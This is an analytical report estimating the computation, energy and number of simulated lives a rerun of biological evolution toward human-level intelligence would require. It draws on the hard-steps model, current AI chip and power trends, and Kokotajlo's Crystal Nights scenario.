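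The lineages were not fully independent, however. They evolved on the same planet, and all inherited a nervous system, which may have evolved only once. Their common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature without which large brains were impossible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. Crows, elephants and people also all evolved in the aftermath of the asteroid impact that killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If large brains could spread on land only after that, their separate success partly reflects one piece of luck. This objection applies less to octopuses.

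Evolution also might not have been able to build human intelligence from these other brains. Chess programs beat people at chess, but enlarging one doesn't make it a general thinker, and the methods an octopus brain uses may have similar limits.

The evidence also doesn't extend to human-level mental ability, which has appeared only once. We may not learn much from this about how hard it is to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that it might have evolved several times among hominins, or among primates generally, before humans took over the niche and drove their rivals to extinction. They also cite a comparison of species that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other species. But a precursor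 shows only that an ability could begin to evolve, and the remaining steps may still have taken luck.

Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from wormlike animals. There may be a hard step between the abilities of a chimpanzee or a crow and those of a human. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain. Observers would find such an ancestor in their past however rare that kind of brain was. In that third case, a programmer might start a rerun with a nervous system that looks just as good but can never evolve into a human one.

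### What the timing implies

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime, even though the evolution of animals and the burning of stars seem to have little to do with each other.

Carter considered how long evolution typically takes to produce observers on a planet like ours. If it takes far less time than a planet remains habitable, people should probably have appeared much earlier. If it takes about the same time, the match is a coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them while still habitable, probably late in that period. Carter preferred the last explanation, which implies that the Earth was lucky.

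The luck would lie in what later writers call hard steps, innovations whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) explained how such steps look in hindsight. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds (own calculation). In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The average time left over is also 0.24 hours.

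The time a hard step took gives almost no information about how hard it was. The time left in the habitable window after the last hard step is similar to the time between steps, so we can use it to estimate how many there were. With n hard steps in a window of length T, the average gap is T / (n + 1).

Carter's original estimate was one or two steps, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. Later climate models reduced this to about one billion. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) therefore raised the number to between four and eight. Its six candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals, and human civilisation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimated six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve,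 from the habitable time remaining and the time life took to appear.

A much larger number of hard steps is unlikely. If there were n hard steps, the chance that the last one would come as early as ours did, about 80% of the way through the window, is roughly 0.8^n. Shulman and Bostrom give 21% for seven steps. For 14 steps it is about 5%, and for 100 it is about three in ten billion (own calculations). Luck therefore cannot have sped up evolution at hundreds of points, although a single hard step could still have been almost impossible.

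Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets, given that the common ancestor of all living things appears to have lived 4.2 billion years ago. Someone who began with even odds would still give a slow origin a 7% chance (own calculation). This matters for a rerun that starts from chemistry, but not for one that starts from animals with neurons.

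### How rare, and whether hard steps exist

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to calculate how improbable our history was. The four steps in their fullest model are the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sex and human intelligence. Before considering the fossils, they assumed that each step's average waiting time could be anywhere between 10^-14 and 10^10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then took the dates of the steps into account, and corrected for observers seeing only histories in which all four steps happened in time.

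Using one set of fossil dates, the model gives an 89% probability that fewer than one in 10^24 Earth-like planets complete all four steps while they are habitable, up from 29% before the dates were included. The probability that more than 1% of planets succeed is 0.03%.

The fossil record rules out very short waiting times, but it cannot distinguish a waiting time of a trillion years from one of a billion trillion. The probability given to the extreme cases therefore depends on the longest waiting time the researchers allowed. With their limit of 10^10 billion years, the lowest possible chance of success is about 3 × 10^-39 (own calculation). A limit of about four billion years for each of the four steps would have given a 50% probability that more than a tenth of planets succeed. They consider that limit far too restrictive given how little anyone knows about these steps, but figures such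 as 10^-24 mostly reflect that same lack of knowledge. They acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse their conclusion.

Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) question whether there were any hard steps. Writers usually identify hard steps by their uniqueness, but an innovation may look unique for other reasons. Other lineages that evolved it may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first lineage to evolve it may have filled the niche and kept the others out. Biologists long thought that eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei, had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, more than a billion years ago. They then discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know there had been a second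 origin.

One explanation for the late arrival of humans is that the environment changed. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53% to 59% as much oxygen as in today's air. The atmosphere first reliably had that much about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after they could have survived, and luck isn't needed to explain the near-coincidence that puzzled Carter.

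Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea by changing their model so that land vertebrates could not evolve before oxygen rose, and intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates. The model still assigned more than 60% probability to success rates below one in 10^12, although this result again depended heavily on their broad assumptions about waiting times. Carter had objected that the rise of oxygen may itself have resulted from a hard step, since living things produced it. Mills and colleagues accept that their explanation fails if such planetary changes were improbable, and they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

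If critics of the hard-steps model are right, a rerun would take much less computation. A programmer could supply enough oxygen from the beginning and would not have to repeat the search on other planets. The dispute also affects estimates of how rare civilisations are. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that the criticism has reduced the impact of the alien-civilisation model by Hanson and colleagues, which assumes hard steps.

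### The price of a longer run

Ege Erdil, who estimated evolution's computation from the Earth's energy supply, used the same model to calculate how large the correction for luck might be. At first he thought one should divide the computation by the probability of success. If one Earth in 10^20 succeeds, a programmer would need about 10^20 Earths' worth of computation, and the estimate would be useless as a practical limit.

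His figure of 10^20 comes from the model, in which expanding civilisations originate roughly a billion light years apart. He estimated that a cube of space that wide contains about 10^20 planets, which implies that each planet has a chance of about 10^-20 of producing an expanding civilisation over some ten billion years.

A simulated planet does not have to become uninhabitable, so a run can be extended to raise its chance of success. If success requires n hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to T^n, as long as T is short compared with the average wait for each step. With ten hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^10, or about 1,000. Raising a chance of 10^-20 to roughly even odds requires a run 10^(20/n) times as long, which is 100 times as long for ten steps.

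Cancer follows the same law. Hanson and colleagues explain that a cell must usually collect six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and that the risk rises with age as a power of time. The process runs in about 3 × 10^13 cells of a body at once, and in roughly 40% of people at least one cell eventually becomes cancerous.

The table applies Erdil's formula to different numbers of hard steps. The last column assumes that every step is equally hard and uses a more exact formula. In that formula, the chance of success is T^n divided by n! and by the product of the steps' average waiting times. All the figures are this report's calculations, except Erdil's figures for one, two and ten steps.

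| Hard steps | Extra orders of magnitude (20/n) | How many times longer the run must be | Average time to finish, in Earth-length runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 220 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 46 | 105 |

A longer run needs far fewer lives and far less computation than separate Earths because its progress is kept. Of 10^20 separate Earths, many will complete nine steps out of ten and then run out of time, losing all their progress, while a single long run can continue until the tenth step happens. Multiplying the roughly 3 × 10^30 animals that have lived by the factor of 100 for the longer run gives 3 × 10^32 lives, while 10^20 separate Earths would contain 3 × 10^50. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would become 10^43 for the longer run and 10^61 for the separate Earths (own calculations).

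Programmers with many computers could run a thousand worlds side by side and, whenever one completed a hard step, replace the other 999 with copies of it. The total simulated time across all the worlds would be the same on average as in one long run (own calculation). This works only if the programmers can recognise the step when it happens, which might be difficult if it is a subtle change in how neurons connect.

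Erdil's factor is also the minimum for a given number of steps, because the total waiting time is shortest when all the steps are equally hard. If nine of the ten steps each took ten Earth-length runs on average and the tenth accounted for the rest of the improbability, the tenth would take about 28,000 runs, and the whole chain would take more than 100 times as long as in the table (own calculation). As Hanson's locks illustrate, we cannot tell from the dates of the steps whether one was much harder than the others.

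Some evolutionary steps succeed or fail immediately and allow no recovery, so more time does not improve their odds. Hanson and colleagues call these "try-once" steps. An early nervous system that fills every niche but cannot be extended into a human brain would be one such failure. Shulman and Bostrom add that these dead ends cannot be detected from the timing evidence. A programmer would have to start again with a different nervous system, though not from the origin of life.

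The figure of 10^-20 is uncertain, and it counts planets that nobody would simulate because they are too hot, too cold or too dry for animals. If only one planet in 1,000 is suitable, the chance for a suitable planet is 10^-17, and the factor by which ten hard steps lengthen the run falls from 100 to 50 (own calculation). But without a reason to trust the model of alien civilisations, there is no lower limit on the chance. If one planet in 10^1000 succeeded, ten hard steps would make the run 10^100 times longer (own calculation). Erdil worried that in an infinite universe the number of failed planets for each success could be arbitrarily large.

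### If the important changes came late

A correction for all of life's hard steps would be too large for a rerun that starts with the first nervous systems. Five of Carter's six candidate steps had happened by the time large animals appeared, about 600 million years ago. If there were ten equally hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, each would take about 120 billion years on average, or 200 times as long as animals with neurons have existed. The rerun would need about 6 × 10^32 animal lives if one such step were still to come, but if none were, the total would stay at 3 × 10^30, with no correction for this kind of luck (own calculations).

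Erdil thought there might be no hard steps between apes and humans. Hard steps should be separated by about as much time as the Earth has left, which is many hundreds of millions of years, and the change from apes to humans took only a few million. He suggested that if general intelligence depends mainly on that change, the selection effect may not matter, though he remained unsure. *Two Types of Future Filters* extends the argument and concludes that a hard step in the past half-billion years is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious and allow for at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

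The difference matters because the equal-gap rule is about how long a step took, not when it finished. If the last hard step could have happened in any mammal with a fairly large brain, it might have taken 100 million years or more, even though it would look sudden in the one line of apes where it happened. Two separate hard steps in the past six million years are much less likely. If there were six hard steps in all and the last came in that period, the chance that another did too is about 0.7% (own calculation).

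Setbacks can make a hard step look quick. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) added catastrophes and evolutionary dead ends to the hard-steps model. If a disaster can undo earlier progress, observers arise only in histories where the next step came before the next disaster. The gap between steps then depends on how often disasters happen, not on how long the planet stays habitable. A gap of six million years would be typical only if setbacks came about once every six million years (own calculation). Disasters that affect all animals are rarer than that, but the rate is less implausible for setbacks to a single lineage of large apes, given that a species such as *T. rex* lasted only about 2.5 million years.

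Shulman and Bostrom considered disasters of this kind and judged that they would have a modest effect at plausible rates. Longer intervals between disasters are rarer, but they give evolution more opportunities, so the two effects partly cancel.

If the last step did take luck, the number of lives needed to repeat it depends on how many other animals the simulation has to include. Six million years is 1% of the history of nervous systems, so repeating that period 100 times with every nematode and insect would double the total number of lives. If the simulation included only land vertebrates, each repeat would contain about 6 × 10^19 lives, and it would take about 50 billion repeats to double the total (own calculations).

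## What a rerun would demand of computers and energy

In 2012 the most powerful supercomputer in the world was Japan's K computer, which performed about 10^16 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom compared it with the 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s that they thought a one-year rerun would need. Commodity computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, a trend usually called Moore's law. They concluded that even another century of this growth would not close the gap. More hardware, specialised chips or a longer run could add only a few orders of magnitude.

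At the lower end, the gap was 15 orders of magnitude, which would take 100.5 years to close at that pace, so the claim that a century would not be enough was right by about six months. With the corrected lower end of 10^34 FLOP/s, the gap is 18 orders of magnitude and would take 121 years to close, until 2133. Using the newer neuron count and the shorter history of nervous systems reduces this corrected requirement about 50-fold and the wait to 109 years. The upper end was 188 years away (own calculations).

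### The machines of 2026

The price of computing has fallen a little more slowly than they assumed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, it grows tenfold about every 8.3 years and would take about 150 years to grow by 18 orders of magnitude (own calculation).

The largest machines have grown much faster than this because companies have spent far more on them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* names Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 it would match 1.1 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips used as a common unit for comparing different chips. Each H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, based on the advertised rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Colossus 2 would therefore run at about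 10^21 FLOP/s, 100,000 times as fast as the K computer (own calculations).

That is a gain of five orders of magnitude in 14 years, while the 2012 trend would have given two. Part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic, since the K computer's rating is for 64-bit numbers. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 64 to 16 bits accounts for a factor of about four (own calculation). Epoch AI thinks developers have little left to gain this way, because AI programs already use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

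Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running. Its *Data Insights* reports that total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100s, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, by the end of 2026 (own extrapolation).

The table shows how long all of these chips would take to perform three of the totals if they ran nonstop at full speed and did nothing else. The lowest total, 10^35 FLOP, is close to the smallest of Ahuja and Schmidt's lower limits. The middle one is Cotra's evolution anchor, and the highest is Erdil's estimate from the Earth's energy supply. The last column assumes that capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of new capacity have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. All results are this report's own calculations.

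| Total FLOP | Time on all the AI chips of 2026 | Years of growth before a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 63,000 years | 12 |
| 10^41 | 63 billion years | 27 |
| 10^45 | 630 trillion years | 37 |

The middle run would take more than four times the age of the universe, which is about 14 billion years. In a single year, all the chips together could perform 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. A one-year rerun would therefore have to use 11 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's total (own calculations). Of the savings Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, 5 and 10 orders of magnitude would be too small, and 25 is hard to believe.

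Besides speed, the computers would need enough memory to store the state of every animal alive at the same time, and running the program more slowly would not reduce the amount of memory needed. One byte for each connection in 5 × 10^20 nematodes comes to 3.5 × 10^24 bytes, about 900,000 times the fast memory of 50 million H100s (own calculation). A program could regenerate some of the wiring when needed, as Izhikevich's did, or keep idle worms on slower storage and take longer to fetch them. Epoch AI thinks fast memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

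### Why the trend cannot simply continue

The 27-year figure assumes a growth rate that depends on rising spending and power. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per joule each year, so if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the power it draws must still grow about 1.8-fold a year (own calculation).

AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). That is comparable to the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at about 31 gigawatts. If AI computing now uses 50 gigawatts and keeps growing at the same rate, in a little over seven years it will need as much electricity as the world currently generates, about 3.5 terawatts. After the 12 years of growth in the first row of the table, it would need 15 times current world generation. After 27 years, it would draw about twice the power of all the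 sunlight that reaches the Earth (own calculations).

Epoch AI reports that additions to capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, but that growth has since slowed to the current rate. It also finds some sign of a further slowdown, though this is not statistically significant. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and the most complex machines it uses come from one supplier, ASML, so the slowest step in this supply chain limits how fast production can grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, compared with a capacity of about 7 gigawatts at the largest American power plant.

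Ostrovsky mentions that computing could grow more than this suggests if AI transforms the economy. Demand could keep rising well beyond 2030, and a much richer world could build many more power plants. The limit would then be the energy available on the planet.

### The steps that have to happen in order

Dividing the total computation by the number of chips assumes that the chips can share all the work. They can simulate different animals at the same time, but they cannot simulate a worm's offspring before the worm itself.

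A program that advances its neurons one millisecond at a time needs 1.9 × 10^19 consecutive steps to cover 600 million years. To finish within a year, it would have to take 6 × 10^11 steps a second. A fast chip's clock ticks about 2 × 10^9 times a second, so the run would last 300 years even if each step took a single tick, and real steps take many. At the speed needed to finish in a year, light would travel only half a millimetre during each step, which would severely limit communication between chips (own calculations).

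Shulman and Bostrom's one-year run, which would simulate evolution a billion times faster than it happened, is useful for comparing computers but would be a poor plan for an actual project. A 300-year run could use a computer 300 times slower, but would need the same total energy. Programmers could shorten the run by using longer time steps or simulated animals that mature sooner, though either change might alter what evolves.

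Experimenters could avoid simulating a physical world by letting the simulated brains control robots in the real one. Shulman and Bostrom thought that, with robots large enough to see, repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years, because the robots would have to live in real time. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

### How much energy it would take

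Using more chips would shorten a run but would not reduce the energy it needs. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^12 FLOP per joule (own calculation), excluding power for cooling. A data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws slightly more power, about 1,037 megawatts, but has less computing capacity.

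At 10^12 FLOP per joule, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so collecting that much energy would take nearly 20,000 years, even if none of the light were reflected or used by plants. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which would supply the same energy in about four minutes.

Better chips would reduce the energy, but not below the Landauer limit. The table's last column assumes 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the cautious end of Erdil's range, which at 300 K requires about 3 × 10^-18 joules per FLOP. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

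| Total FLOP | Energy with today's chips | In sunlight reaching the Earth | In the Sun's whole output | Near the Landauer limit, in sunlight reaching the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 10^23 J | 7 days | less than a millisecond | 2 seconds |
| 10^41 | 10^29 J | 19,000 years | 4 minutes | 20 days |
| 10^45 | 10^33 J | 190 million years | 30 days | 540 years |

If each FLOP took 100 bit erasures, the figures in the last column would be a tenth as large, and computers that erased no bits could reduce them further.

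Today's chips use over 300,000 times as much energy per FLOP as the last column assumes. If their efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, they will reach that level in about 38 years, in the mid-2060s. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts is 50 times as efficient as today's chips, which would match it in about 12 years at the same rate (own calculations). No one knows whether the trend will last that long.

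The chips would also be unaffordable. The H100 sold for $34,000, and leading AI chips are used to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Running at full speed for that long, an H100 performs about 10^23 FLOP, so buying enough of them for 10^35 FLOP would cost about $3 × 10^16, or about 240 years of world economic output. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the price would fall to $1 trillion around 2060.

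The same trend would bring the cost of 10^41 FLOP down to $1 trillion around 2110, but the electricity alone would cost about $4,000 trillion at five cents a kilowatt-hour, even with the chips in the table's last column (own calculations).

### Which reruns could fit on Earth

A rerun of 10^35 FLOP would take about 900 years of the world's electricity at the present rate with today's chips, or about 18 years with chips as efficient as a brain. Solar panels covering 1% of the Earth's land and turning a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 5 × 10^13 watts, which could power the run on the brain-like chips in a little over a year (own calculations). The project would be far larger than anything people have built, but the planet has enough energy for it. The difficulty is getting the total down to 10^35 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Unless evolution did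 much less computing than she estimated, only a more efficient search can achieve that reduction.

A rerun of the full 10^41 FLOP could not be done on Earth with existing chips. With chips near the Landauer limit, the same solar panels could supply enough energy for it in about 170 years. Finishing in one year would take 9 × 10^15 watts, about 2,600 times the world's present electricity generation. If that power came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would average 18 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Erdil's correction for luck lengthens the run 100-fold if there were ten hard steps, which would turn the 170 years into 17,000 (own calculations).

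A run of 10^45 FLOP would need centuries of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even with chips near the limit, so the energy would have to be collected in space. Finishing the run in one year would take about a twelfth of the Sun's output with today's chips. With far better chips it would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output, which is still more than 500 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth (own calculations).

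The more detailed simulations would need far more. Giving each nematode its own world as complex as Minecraft would take about 2.5 × 10^48 FLOP. That would use the Sun's entire output for 200 years with today's chips, or for five hours with chips near the physical limit of efficiency. The most detailed model of neurons, with the newer neuron count, would need 8 × 10^49 FLOP, or about a week of the Sun's output even near that limit. Only a civilisation that had surrounded its star with collectors could run either simulation (own calculations).

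Shulman and Bostrom called the requirements for complete microphysical accuracy "utterly infeasible", and the energy needed supports their view. One blogger estimated that updating every atom would take at least 10^75 FLOP. A computer running near the Landauer limit would need as much energy for this as 20 trillion stars like the Sun give off over their whole lifetimes (own calculation).

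## How many lives a rerun would contain

To turn a total in FLOP into a number of lives, divide it by the computation that one life takes:

lives = total FLOP / (FLOP/s per organism × average lifespan in seconds)

Cotra put a nematode's nervous system at 10^4 FLOP/s. If the average nematode lives for five weeks, or about 3 × 10^6 seconds, each life takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP, and 10^41 FLOP is enough for 3 × 10^30 lives. She estimated that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, so 10^41 FLOP is enough for only 10^17 human lives of that length, or about half as many if people live to 70. The table also includes a small fish, whose 5 million neurons are each assumed to take as much computation as a human neuron. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

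| Animal | FLOP/s | Average lifespan | FLOP per life | Lives for 10^41 FLOP | Neuron-seconds for 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 5 weeks | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^39 |
| Small fish | 5 × 10^10 | 1 year | 1.6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^22 | 10^37 |
| Human | 10^15 | 32 years | 10^24 | 10^17 | 9 × 10^36 |

A given amount of computation could simulate 30 trillion times as many nematode lives as human lives, but only about 350 times as many nematode neuron-seconds as human ones. The neuron-second counts differ only because, in Cotra's figures, a worm's neuron takes much less computation to simulate than a human one.

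The nematode figure equals the census total for the whole of history only by coincidence, because Cotra's larger population and shorter period cancel out.

Lifespan affects the number of lives but not the FLOP. Simulating a constant 10^21 worms takes the same computation whether each one lives for a day or a year, because a new worm replaces each one that dies. 10^41 FLOP would cover 10^32 lives if the average lifespan were one day, and 3 × 10^29 if it were one year (own calculations).

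These figures are also upper estimates, because they count only the computation needed for neurons. A crude simulated body would take about 250 times as much computation as a worm's nervous system, so a program that gave each worm a body could run only about 10^28 lives (own calculation).

### Four possible reruns

A faithful rerun would include every animal since neurons first evolved. Someone who wanted only human-level intelligence might simulate vertebrates alone, start with an early ape, or test artificial brains directly without imitating nature. The table compares these four options.

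The first two rows come from the historical totals for each group. The ape row assumes a single chain of populations lasting 25 million years, with a million apes alive at any time, an average lifespan of 20 years and 3 × 10^10 neurons per ape, about a third of the human number. The search in the last row tests 2 × 10^18 candidates, each with a human-sized brain that runs for one minute. Selection would need that many candidates to accumulate the 80 million useful bits that Baum attributes to the human genome, if it found them 40 bits at a time. The ape and search inputs are assumptions, and the results are this report's own calculations.

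| Rerun | Lives | Life-years | Neuron-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals since the first neurons | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^39 |
| Vertebrates only | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^38 |
| The line from early apes | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Abstract search with one-minute tests | 2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^12 | 10^31 |

The abstract search has more than a million times as many lives as the ape rerun, but about a seventh as many life-years and less than half as many neuron-seconds. If each test lasted three minutes, the search would still have fewer life-years than the ape rerun but more neuron-seconds, because its brains are nearly three times as large (own calculations). So neither life-years nor neuron-seconds can substitute for the other.

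The gap between the two largest reruns also depends on whether it is measured in lives, neuron activity or computation. Leaving out the invertebrates keeps only one life in six million but about a fiftieth of the neuron activity. It may not reduce the computation much. If every vertebrate neuron needed 10^4 FLOP/s, the figure for human neurons, vertebrates alone would take 10^42 FLOP, ten times Cotra's total for all animals (own calculations). Fish neurons probably need less because they have fewer synapses.

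The ape rerun would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP and the abstract search about 10^35 (own calculations), which is near the limit of what the Earth's energy could plausibly supply. They don't need more because they start with something that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. The ape rerun needs a working simulated ape to start, and nobody can write one. It also leaves out the ape's prey, predators and parasites, except as simpler imitations.

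The search would work only if small steps lead to intelligence and a minute is long enough to recognise it. Shulman and Bostrom thought short tests plausible, citing AI programs that work in very abstract settings, such as those that prove theorems or play simple games. A human newborn, however, would fail almost any such test. If each candidate needed a year to learn before its test, the search would contain 2 × 10^18 life-years and take 6 × 10^40 FLOP, more than half of Cotra's total (own calculations). The number of candidates is even less certain, since it depends on how many bits must be right at once in each step.

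A life is also harder to define when a test lasts one minute. If a programmer tests the same candidate 20 times, each time from a fresh copy with no memory of the other tests, that could count as one life or 20, just as the number of fish lives depends on whether eggs count. The number of neuron-seconds is the same either way.

### Savings and bad luck as multipliers

Shulman and Bostrom suggest possible savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but how much these would reduce the number of lives depends on where the savings come from.

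If the search needs fewer candidates, perhaps because the programmer selects only for intelligence, the lives, life-years, neuron-seconds and FLOP all fall together. A neuron model that takes less computation reduces only the FLOP. Shorter tests reduce everything except the number of lives, which may even rise if the programmer uses the saved computation to test more candidates. With 10^35 FLOP, a programmer could run 10^11 human-sized brains for 32 years each, or nearly 2 × 10^18 for a minute each (own calculations). Making a rerun more efficient therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of lives in it.

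The correction for luck has the opposite effect, because it lengthens the simulation and increases everything in it proportionally. Ahuja and Schmidt list this correction as up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47 FLOP. In Erdil's formula, a correction of six orders corresponds to a little over three hard steps, and a correction of two orders corresponds to ten (own calculation).

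The next table applies both multipliers to the 3 × 10^30 lives of the faithful rerun, assuming that the whole saving comes from needing fewer candidates. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Saving | No correction for luck | Run 100 times longer | Run a million times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^36 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^31 |
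| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^11 |

The bottom row is hard to take seriously. Without a correction for luck, it implies that human intelligence would emerge from 300,000 lives, mostly of worms, which is less than a tenth of the number of nematodes in one square metre of good soil. With a saving of five orders of magnitude and a run a million times longer, the rerun would contain ten times as many lives as the Earth's actual history.

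The two multipliers are not independent. A programmer who made a hard step easier, for example by rewarding half-finished stages that natural selection did not reward, would reduce both the number of candidates and the need for luck. Multiplying the full saving by the full correction would overstate the total. Applying the saving to the abstract search would also count it twice, since that design already leaves out nearly everything that evolution did.

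The starting point affects the number of lives more than luck does. If the ape rerun had to last a million times longer because one late step was very improbable, it would contain about 10^18 lives, still 400,000 times fewer than the vertebrate rerun without a similar extension. However, it would take 2 × 10^41 FLOP, twice Cotra's total (own calculations).

### A shortened rerun: Crystal Nights

The most concrete proposal for a rerun is in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOMs" means orders of magnitude. He imagined a fairy that makes every computer 10^12 times faster in 2016, and asked what AI developers could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas of that time. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. With the speedup, a similar project could use 10^35.

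Kokotajlo described five projects that would use this budget. One, Crystal Nights, is meant for people who suspect that human brains have some special ingredient that today's neural networks would lack at any size. Programmers would search for the ingredient by rerunning evolution in a virtual world the size of a planet, with much better physics and graphics than any current video game. They would fill it with primitive creatures that had very different bodies and minds, and let it run for up to a billion simulated years. Each creature's virtual genome would be a library of code for building its body and mind, and sexual reproduction could exchange whole modules of that code.

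Because Cotra's estimate is 10^41 FLOP and the budget is 10^35, the project has to be a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo suggested several ways to achieve this:

- The run could start with advanced animals, such as large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually. He thought this might save one or two orders of magnitude. Programmers would still begin with small brains, but would spend only a fraction of the budget on them.
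- The creatures could have "magic traits". They might come back to life several times after dying, or pass on parts of their trained brains to their offspring. Large brains would use little energy, and no skull or birth canal would limit their size.
- Programmers could stop wasteful contests, such as the one that gives deer ever larger antlers. They could also raise the mutation rate and rescue species that had stopped improving.
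- The world could reward intelligence far more than the Earth ever did. Monoliths might hand out food to creatures that solved reasoning puzzles, and some might teach English. Kokotajlo compared this to dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than evolution in the wild.

He put a number only on the first of these shortcuts, so no estimate supports the other four or five orders of magnitude. He said that he was a philosopher, not an evolutionary biologist, and that a team of experts would think of more shortcuts.

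Kokotajlo did not say how many creatures the world would hold, but the computation budget limits the number. The table shows how many creatures of a single kind the budget could support for a billion years if all the computation went into their neurons. The rodent has 10^8 neurons, each using 10^4 FLOP/s, and lives for a year. The other two creatures have the same values as before. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

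| Brain | FLOP/s | Alive at once | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Rodent | 10^12 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Human | 10^15 | 3,000 | 10^11 |

The computing budget would allow the whole planet as many nematodes as live in about 60 square kilometres of good soil, or 3,000 creatures with brains like ours. In a population of 3,000, genetic drift would make selection miss many small improvements. Starting late and running only 25 million years would allow about 130,000 human-sized brains at once (own calculations), so the budget seems to suit a late start much better than a full history.

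Simulating the whole planet would take more computation than simulating the brains. With physics as detailed as a commenter under Sempere's post suggested, the Earth's surface would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which would use up the whole budget of 10^35 FLOP in about 600 simulated years (own calculation). The commenter also proposed computing in detail only the places where the creatures are. For 3,000 creatures, that would take about a thousandth as much computation as their brains (own calculation). The empty regions would still have to look and behave consistently when a creature returned to them, and storing their state would take memory.

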